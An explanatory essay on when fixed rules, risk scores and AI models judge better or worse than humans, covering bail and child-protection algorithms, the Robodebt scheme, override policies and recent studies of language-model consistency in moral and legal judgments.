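An algorithm can only learn to predict what somebody has recorded. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime. The police arrest half of them in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second, which has fewer patrols. The records will show new arrests for 10% of defendants in the first neighborhood and 5% in the second.

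An algorithm trained on these records will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although people from both neighborhoods are equally likely to offend. If the court jails everyone rated above 8%, it will jail every defendant from the first neighborhood and none from the second. The algorithm will look accurate when tested on more arrest records, because those records contain the same error.

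Judges who read arrest records make this mistake too, but to varying degrees. Some know which neighborhoods the police patrol most and discount the arrests there. A fixed rule repeats the error in every case, so a defendant has no chance of getting a judge who corrects for it. This is bias in the error equation, and consistency doesn't reduce it.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem if the arrest records already reflect race. Judges aren't neutral either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) compared Black and white defendants in New York with the same risk of misconduct, and attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities in jailing. Failure to appear is a better record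 than arrest because the court notes whether every released defendant shows up, which doesn't depend on the police catching anyone. It can still mislead because it includes absences for family emergencies.

The Colorado score predicts foster care, which is an agency decision, not a direct record of abuse. If the agency has been too quick to remove children from poor families, the score will count poverty as a sign of danger. It also relies heavily on past contact with the agency, so frequently investigated families will score higher, which may lead to more investigations. Its designers chose foster care because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's files.

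Grimon and Mills could check this choice against hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect, across racial groups, sexes and income levels. Hospital records also have gaps, since some parents avoid taking an injured child to a doctor. But these gaps are unlikely to match the agency's, so the agreement between the two sources is reassuring. Crimes that never lead to an arrest are harder to check this way, because victim surveys can show how many there were but usually not which defendants committed them.

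## Unusual cases and the people who override the rule

A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the movies on a particular night. It gives Professor X an 84% chance of going this Friday. Then the sociologist learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so the prediction is obviously wrong. Paul Meehl used this example in 1954, and broken-leg cases take their name from it.

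Each decisive fact of this kind is rare, but there are many of them, and Grove and Meehl accept that together they could affect a sizable share of cases. They also agree that anyone should override the formula for Professor X, but they doubt that the cases people compare to his are like it. Anyone can see the cast, and nobody in a hip cast goes to the movies. A parole board that believes a prisoner has changed has much weaker grounds for overriding the formula, because it may have misjudged him, and some prisoners who have sincerely changed still reoffend.

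We can calculate how strong a fact has to be before it should reverse a prediction. A probability of 84% means odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. A new fact changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the fact if Professor X goes out ÷ chance of seeing it if Professor X stays home)

The fact therefore has to be more than 5.25 times as likely among people who stay home as among people who go out. A hip cast easily passes this test. Suppose instead that Professor X sounded tired on the phone, and that this is twice as likely among people who stay home. The odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a 72% chance of going. Someone who overrides the formula because of the phone call is giving real evidence too much weight.

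### When overrides help

Allowing overrides helps only if the errors people correct outweigh the errors they introduce. Suppose a rule decides 1,000 cases and gets all of them right except 20 exceptional ones. A reviewer who can override the rule recognizes 15 of those 20. Whether her overrides help overall then depends on how many of the other 980 cases she mistakes for exceptions.

| The reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Total mistakes |
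|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrongly overrides 1% of ordinary cases | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrongly overrides 5% of ordinary cases | 15 | 49 | 54 |

Even a reviewer who is right about 95% of ordinary cases nearly triples the number of mistakes, because there are 49 ordinary cases for every exceptional one. To break even, she could wrongly override only about 1.5% of the ordinary cases. She may never notice the problem. Grove and Meehl think people who override formulas remember the mistakes they prevented and forget the ones they caused.

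The table counts all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly applying the rule to an exceptional case does four times as much harm as wrongly making an exception, the 15 corrections prevent as much harm as 60 spoiled answers cause, and even the reviewer in the last row does more good than harm. People who accept every number in the table can therefore disagree about whether to allow overrides, because they weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

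Real rules also make mistakes in ordinary cases, so some overrides are right by luck. Grove and Meehl's argument allows for this. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. Studies comparing the two show that they aren't, so experts' departures from the formula can't be right more often than wrong. But almost half of those studies were ties, which implies that the departures helped accuracy about as much as they hurt it.

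Most of these departures probably had nothing to do with broken legs. Experts also disagree with a formula because they weigh the same facts differently or inconsistently. Suppose an expert disagrees with a formula in 200 cases. In 20 of them she has spotted a real exception, and she is right in 18. In the other 180 she has weighed the facts less well than the formula, and she is right in 72. She is right in only 90 of the 200, although her broken-leg overrides are excellent. If someone persuaded her to give up only those overrides, she would do even worse. Grove and Meehl recognized this possibility and knew of no study that had tested it. They advised following the formula in general but overriding it occasionally, when the exception is clear-cut.

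### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how overrides turned out in about 38,000 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report on each defendant with risk scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest. The tool recommended jail for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

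A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 13 such cases, she chose worse than the tool did, however lenient she is. The researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done by looking at the cases of judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

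About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the remaining 10% did better than the tool, so a person working with a score can beat the score alone.

The successful judges had served about as long as the others, so experience doesn't explain the difference. They also overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The less successful judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, which suggests that their departures from those models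 were mostly noise. The successful judges did better than the models of theirs, so they were probably using relevant information that the tool didn't have.

A survey of the judges suggests what that information was. When deciding whether to require money for bail, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been accused of a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

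A city can't simply reserve discretion for the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. It could teach all judges what the successful ones pay attention to, or include that information in the score.

These judges had little chance to learn about unusual circumstances, though. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearings took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions for the defendant. A man who had missed court because his daughter was in the hospital might never have got to say so. Judges who heard more from defendants might make better overrides, but we can't tell from this study.

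Judges may also change how often they override for reasons unrelated to the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

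### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

Overrides worked better at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and in August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in foster care was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been giving the tool wrong information, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. Most of the errors in the scores were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and checked what the workers had done.

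When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to make this distinction, because after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to leave alone, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference is modest, and they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families.

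The workers weren't ignoring the tool, although they could have produced this pattern even if they had been, because the true score reflects facts they could see for themselves. After the tool arrived, they investigated more of the highest-risk families and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the total share investigated stayed at about 45%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

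De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for this success. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. People who have only worked with a score might find its mistakes harder to spot, which would be a danger for any system that relies on human reviewers to catch errors.

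The hotline workers also faced an easier test than the judges in the bail study. The hotline study compared workers with the score the tool would have given if it had worked properly, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a properly working tool and checked what defendants did. The hotline workers were good at noticing when a score didn't fit the file, but that doesn't show they could improve on a correct score.

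Overrides can also be unfair even when a tool treats people alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges were more likely to accept a recommendation that was mistakenly low for a violent crime, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high.

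### When judges depart from the law

Records can eventually show whether a bail judge's override was a mistake. Mistakes are harder to identify when the rule is the law itself, because a judge who departs from it may have erred or may have seen that the rule was unjust in that case. Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran raise this problem.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal, based on a real case from the former Yugoslavia, that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the four versions of the file, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done when they took part. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by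 precedent. Posner and Saran tried telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither instruction made it behave more like the judges.

Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses a case about whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a passenger injured in a car accident after a friend offered a ride. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that the experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the two sides were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time.

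According to a Washington Post column, the result of the first experiment shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom" (quoted in University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

If experienced judges are better at judging than students are, their willingness to depart from precedent may be wisdom they have gained from experience. Posner and Saran make this argument in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they edited after a language model drafted it. Posner also asked in a 2026 lecture whether anyone would want law students to be judges, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. But judges can also learn bad habits from experience, especially when nobody tells them which of their decisions were mistakes. In the studies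 that compared experts with formulas, experience made little difference to accuracy.

Sympathy in the war-crimes case also probably wasn't a form of equity, in Aristotle's sense of correcting a law as its makers would have wanted. Lawmakers surely knew that some people accused of war crimes would be likable, so if they didn't make an exception for them, they probably didn't want one. The experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the file, so it gives only a rough idea of how much sympathy matters.

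The 52% score in the second experiment doesn't show whether the judges were confused or had a consistent view of what is fair. There were only two possible answers, so judges who guessed would have been right about half the time. But suppose every judge ignored the rules on which state's law applies and chose the law that seemed fairer to the passenger. They would also have been right about half the time if the correct answer was Kansas for half of them and Nebraska for the other half.

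Other evidence suggests that many of the departures were mistakes. The University of Chicago Law School reports that some of the judges got facts or law wrong. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using discretion the standard allows. A fixed rule allows no such discretion, yet judges who had to apply one did only somewhat better, and the difference could have been due to chance. Judges would probably make fewer technical mistakes in real cases, since their law clerks usually research such questions.

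Neither experiment tested cases in which following the law would be plainly unjust, where the argument for human judges is strongest. A language model might do badly on these. When researchers gave GPT-4o and two other models cases in which legal rules conflicted with fairness, the models largely ignored fairness if told to follow the law, and ignored the law if told to be fair, while people tried to balance the two. A judge who corrects an unjust result has to weigh both, so a perfect score on the technical question is weak evidence that a model would recognize when the law needs an exception.

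Posner still wants human judges, even for cases that could go either way. He would like a person to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

### Robodebt

The broken-leg example involves one unusual person, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, consistently applied a simple rule that was wrong for a whole class of people. The government used the scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each two-week period, but the tax office's records gave annual income. When someone didn't provide details of their earnings for each period, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every two weeks.

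Suppose the unemployment benefit is $500 every two weeks, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Maria works for half the year, earning $2,000 every two weeks, and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other half.

| While Maria is unemployed | What happened | What averaging assumes |
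|---|---|---|
| Income every two weeks | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due every two weeks | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |
| Benefit due for 13 periods | $6,500 | $650 |

The system calculates that Maria owes $5,850, though she owes nothing. If someone else had claimed the same benefit while hiding earnings of $1,000 every two weeks all year, the calculation would be right and the debt real. Both people have an annual income of $26,000, so that figure can't show which of them was honest.

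The rule had no noise, but it was biased against people whose income changed during the year, who are common among those claiming unemployment benefits. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases are like Maria's, rather than 20, and the same reviewer catches three-quarters of them while wrongly overriding 5% of the rest. She corrects 300 mistakes and introduces 30. Grove and Meehl advise overriding a rule only rarely, which makes sense when the rule is usually right but would have been harmful here.

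The scheme instead removed much of the human checking. Government staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Those who had lost their payslips or never saw the letter could end up with a debt based on the average.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. The method would have been wrong even without computers, but automation let the government apply it to far more people before anyone stopped it.

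### Ways to handle exceptions

The simplest remedy is to write known exceptions into the rule. A bail formula could ignore court dates that a defendant missed because of a medical emergency. Robodebt could have used averages only for people with steady earnings. A listed exception applies to everyone who qualifies, and people can read it in advance, but it covers only cases that somebody thought of beforehand.

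Another remedy is to let people appeal to a panel, as American hospitals do with liver transplants. The MELD score uses mainly blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant, and patients with higher scores generally get priority. The score works badly for some patients with liver cancer, because their blood tests may look fairly normal while the tumor grows until a transplant can no longer cure them. Their doctors can ask the panel for a higher score.

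Until 2019, regional boards decided these requests. Some approved many more than others, which brought back some of the noise that the score was meant to remove. A national board with written guidance then replaced the regional ones. Liver cancer was common enough that the system already listed it as an exception with standard criteria, instead of leaving each case to a board. But for years, patients with extra points for cancer were less likely to die while waiting than other patients with the same score. This suggested that they were getting too many extra points, and the system reduced the number several times.

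Panels can also make overrides more accurate. Suppose three reviewers are each as accurate as the one who changed 49 right answers to wrong ones, and at least two must agree before they override the rule. If their mistakes are independent, they will catch about 17 of the 20 exceptions and change about 7 right answers to wrong ones. Real reviewers read the same file and share some prejudices, so the improvement would be smaller.

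Requiring a supervisor's approval is an easier check, but it may favor overrides in one direction. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers could recommend overriding the risk score in some situations with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always recommended jail. One possible reason is that an officer may be blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble.

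Appeals help only the people who make them, and they may leave the rule unchanged. From 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled against some Robodebt debts because income averaging was not a lawful basis for them. The government accepted the decisions in those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. An appeal panel would be more useful if the agency had to review its rule whenever several people won for the same reason.

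A system can also decide ordinary cases itself and pass doubtful ones to a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a method in which an algorithm learns when to leave a case to a human, based on how accurate each is likely to be. In one study of medical diagnosis, a similar division of work was more accurate than either the doctors or the algorithm alone.

The table compares these arrangements using the earlier 1,000 cases, on the assumption that listed exceptions cover half of the 20 unusual cases and that the system passes 100 cases to a person, including 15 of the unusual ones.

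| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One person reviews every case | 15 | 49 | 54 |
| Rule with listed exceptions | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two of three reviewers must agree | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| One person reviews 100 doubtful cases | 11 | 4 | 13 |

The same reviewer who nearly tripled the mistakes when she checked every case now reduces them by about a third. A smaller share of her overrides are false alarms because 15% of the cases she sees are exceptional instead of 2%, though she is no better at recognizing exceptions.

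This works only if the system can identify doubtful cases. The government's own records showed that Maria had claimed benefits for only half the year, so the system could have identified her case as doubtful. But nothing in the formula's data pointed to Professor X's broken leg, so that prediction looked as reliable as any other. To find cases like that, an agency has to let people report new facts, and it also has to check a random sample of the decisions that its system doesn't mark as doubtful.

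## Whether today's AI models judge consistently

The argument for rules assumes that the same facts always get the same answer. Language models are sometimes this consistent, as GPT-5 was in Posner and Saran's car accident case, which had a clear legal answer. But on moral questions without one, a model's verdict can depend on chance, how the question is worded and when it is asked.

### Why the same model gives different answers

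A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. The software raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to "guilty" and 30% to "not guilty". At a temperature of 1, it answers "not guilty" 30% of the time. At 0.4 it does so about 11% of the time, and at 0 it should always answer "guilty".

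In practice, a model's verdicts can vary slightly even at temperature 0. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models the same 100 moral scenarios three times each. Verdicts changed between runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and its settings.

Random variation of this kind is easy to reduce. A court can ask a model the same question 15 times and take the majority answer, while doing the same with people would take 15 judges. For the model that answers "not guilty" 30% of the time, taking the majority lowers the chance of "not guilty" to 5%.

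Updates are harder to control, because the company that runs a model can change it or the software around it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August under the same model name. By August, the order of the answer options had roughly half as much influence, and the model had begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about vets. Its tendency to answer "no" hadn't changed. According to the company's documentation, it changes only the systems that serve an existing model to users, not the model itself, and Huang couldn't tell what had caused the differences.

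Such changes may be uncommon. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) retested models on the same questions a month later and found a detectable difference in only 2 of 41 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. A court could also avoid the problem by running its own copy of an open model, which nobody else could update.

### Retelling the same dispute

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how wording affects AI models' verdicts on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each story in eleven ways. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, giving 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten stories. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The last two rows come from a smaller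 test with 100 of the original stories.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs didn't all agree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| A small, irrelevant edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| A remark suggesting who was to blame | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| The point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| The model explains before giving a verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
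| The instructions move to a separate message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

After small edits, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts flipped overall. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that this is close to the rate at which the models' verdicts varied across three runs without edits, which ranged from 4% to 13%. But if a model only occasionally departs from its usual verdict, three runs will fail to agree about three times as often as a single new run will depart from it. So the small edits probably did change some verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

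Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts. In one version a third person described the dispute, and in the other the narrator told it without the forum's slang. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that each kept its original central conflict. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each version, which may explain some of the effect, since changing the instructions alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts.

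In 58% of the flips, the narrator went from being at fault to not being at fault, or the reverse. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the story ended with him asking whether he had done anything wrong. When the rewritten story ended with him saying he didn't think he had, three of the four blamed him.

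As with people, close cases were the least stable. More than half of the verdicts that no one was at fault changed when the story changed, compared with 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other person.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't show the rewritten stories to people, so we can't compare the 24.3% with a human rate. On simple repeats, these models look about as steady as people or steadier. In the studies described earlier, 14% of people switched sides on a sacrificial dilemma after a week, and people departed from their usual choice of kidney patient 6% to 20% of the time. But the models were given different questions, and the people in the dilemma study had a week to forget or reconsider their answers, which has no equivalent for a model.

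### Asking the opposite question

To be consistent, someone who agrees that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment must disagree that it should not. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) used pairs of statements like these to test 16 models on 14 dilemmas. The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, several Chinese models, and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

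The small models disagreed with 76% of the statements that someone should do something and 77% of the statements that they should not, so they mostly disagreed whatever the statement was. The commercial models were more consistent, but some still shifted a good deal. Agreement between models fell from 73% on the positive statements to 59% on the negative ones.

Disagreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction, because an action can be permissible without being required. But people who read a sample of 198 responses found only one that clearly took this position. Counting only "agree" and "disagree" also overstated how often the models endorsed an action, by 38%. Some of the models' answers were really refusals or hedges, so the instability was real but smaller than the raw percentages indicate.

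Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same dilemmas. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed their advice. People showed no such bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that this difference also appeared with everyday dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper lists GPT-4o as the only model that did not lean toward "no". Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

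Huang tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models answered 20 dilemmas about 1.35 million times, while Huang systematically varied the question, the order of the options and their labels. Every model showed a bias related to at least one of these changes. The table compares how repeatable three of the models' answers were with how strongly they leaned toward "no". On the second measure, 0 means reversing the question made no difference on average, and 1 means the model always said "no".

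| Model, with reasoning off | Same answer to the same question days or weeks later | Lean toward "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.6% | 0.08 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most repeatable answers of these models, but its verdicts also depended the most on how Huang asked the question. A model that nearly always answers "no" will give almost perfectly repeatable answers, yet its verdict on the action will reverse whenever the question is reversed. A test that only asked the same question twice would therefore rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most consistent.

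GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This tendency mostly disappeared when Huang reversed the questions in a different way, so measurements of a model's framing effects can depend on how the test itself is framed.

Much of the trouble came from making models choose between labels. When Huang let them state a decision in their own words, they committed to one in 97.5% of responses, and two other models that read the responses agreed on the decision 99.3% of the time. These decisions also matched the models' ratings of the two options fairly well. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight models. Changing the moral term in the question changed 27% of the answers when models had to pick a label, but only 8% when they wrote a sentence.

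When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a story with no instructions, the models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a verdict. They blamed the narrator in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when told to give a verdict first. Huang's models were clearly told to decide, which probably explains why they nearly always did.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes makes their judgments more consistent. Reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no" from 0.91 to about 0.2 in Huang's tests, and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting showed only small biases of every kind. In Elkins and Chun's study, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to framing than the ordinary version.

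Madur found that switching on light reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Without reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. In those 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models gave the same verdict without reasoning, and 6.7 did with it. So the choice of model mattered more in these cases than whether it reasoned first.

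Madur also changed details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different verdicts within 3 of 10 sets of otherwise identical scenarios without reasoning, and within 1 of 10 with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 1 of 10 sets, with or without reasoning. These numbers are small, but supporters of rules most want to remove this kind of inconsistency.

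In Madur's test, each model changed its verdict on at most one of ten reworded scenarios. That rate looks much lower than the 24.3% in the Reddit study, which tested older models. But ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that changes its verdict 2% of the time from one that does so 20% of the time, and Madur's rewordings may have been milder.

Other reasoning models were less consistent. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions for four older ones, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, 19.4% of verdicts flipped. The models rechecked their conclusions most often in cases where their verdicts were least stable, so rechecking seems to be a sign of a hard case rather than a way to make verdicts consistent.

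Newer models aren't always more consistent. In Huang's tests, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off was still influenced by words, labels and order, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its biases. None of these studies tested the most capable models available in December 2026, so the older rates may overstate how inconsistent those models are.

Small models still matter because courts and hospitals may want a system they can run privately. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) to apply a given moral theory to closely related questions. In the worst combination of theory and scenario, the answers contradicted each other in 78% of pairs.

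### Judges who hear arguments

A consistent judge still has to respond to arguments from both sides, but the verdict shouldn't depend mainly on which side has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this in AI models with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 versions of these and other models acted as judge, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several smaller or open models.

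Each advocate model argued for randomly chosen sides, so it should have won about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. Instead, the better advocates won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won about 63% of cases before the least persuadable judge, more than 90% before the most persuadable, and 66% to 79% before the large Claude, Gemini and GPT judges. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports that larger models tended to be somewhat harder to sway.

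To check whether the strong advocates won because they found better arguments, Suttle and Lillis ran a version in which every advocate received a summary of the arguments from the real case. The gap between advocates hardly changed, which suggests that presentation mattered too.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is a good judge, because a model that picked a side at random would also give every advocate a 50% success rate. We also don't know how human judges would score on the same test. They had already disagreed about all 15 cases, and better lawyers presumably help their clients in real courts too.

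Whether this effect counts as noise or bias depends on who gets the better advocates. If advocates are assigned by chance, similar defendants get different results, which is noise. If richer people can usually afford better lawyers or better AI, the errors favor them, which is bias. A court could reduce both problems by giving the two sides the same advocate model.

### Long lists of rules

Some people hope to make models consistent by giving them written rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a model may apply a rule differently when the rule appears in a longer list. They asked six models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and four open models) to judge 500 conversations against 57 rules they adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models.

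In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked this reply against a single rule about regulated advice, such as medical advice, it found a violation. When it checked the reply against all 57 rules at once, including that one, it found no violations.

The two methods should agree if breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set. With two rules, they disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the model, and with all 57, in 40% to 80%. The models almost always became more lenient when they saw the full list, even on a rule about preventing imminent harm. Telling the models to go through the rules one by one helped some and made others worse.

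Part of the increase comes from running more checks. If a model wrongly finds a violation in 2% of its separate checks, it will wrongly flag about 4% of harmless replies with 2 rules and about 68% with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). A single judgment against the full list could then be right more often than the combined separate checks. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules such as "Be warm", which a model may apply too strictly when it checks them alone.

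This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed their verdicts on individual rules. Lawyers also read rules in context, and sometimes they should. But a legal code usually states which rule takes priority, whereas here the reader can't tell why a rule stopped applying. Liao and colleagues give another example in which GPT-OSS-120B excused a reply that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. The friend's condition may be a good reason for leniency, but a court would want that reason stated.

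### One firm answer where people are split

Models can also be too consistent. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 14 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People had already judged the same choices. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and each made every choice 60 times.

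On average, 17.3% of people's answers were for the less popular patient in a pair. When a model repeated its choices, only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual choice. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option, while people chose it more often.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the human figure includes disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from running that model repeatedly. A single person can also be very consistent, especially on easy pairs. But if a national transplant system used one model, that model would replace many doctors who disagree with one another, so disagreement between people is still relevant.

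A model can judge consistently and still disagree with most people. When two patients differed only in how many dependents they had, Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the patient with fewer, while most people chose the one with more. Its answers had little noise, but using it would have applied an unusual value to every patient.

Firm answers also make it harder to identify doubtful cases and send them to a person. If a model picks Patient A every time, a doctor can't tell whether A has a much stronger claim or the decision was close. In the Reddit study, when a model's verdicts on a story varied between runs, rewording the story was more likely to change the verdict, so this variation can be a useful warning. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the warning, but the case is no clearer.

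### How standard wording turns noise into bias

An institution could make a language model almost as repeatable as a formula by keeping one version, fixing the instructions and setting the temperature to 0. But if the model's answer depends on the wording, choosing a standard wording can replace noise with bias.

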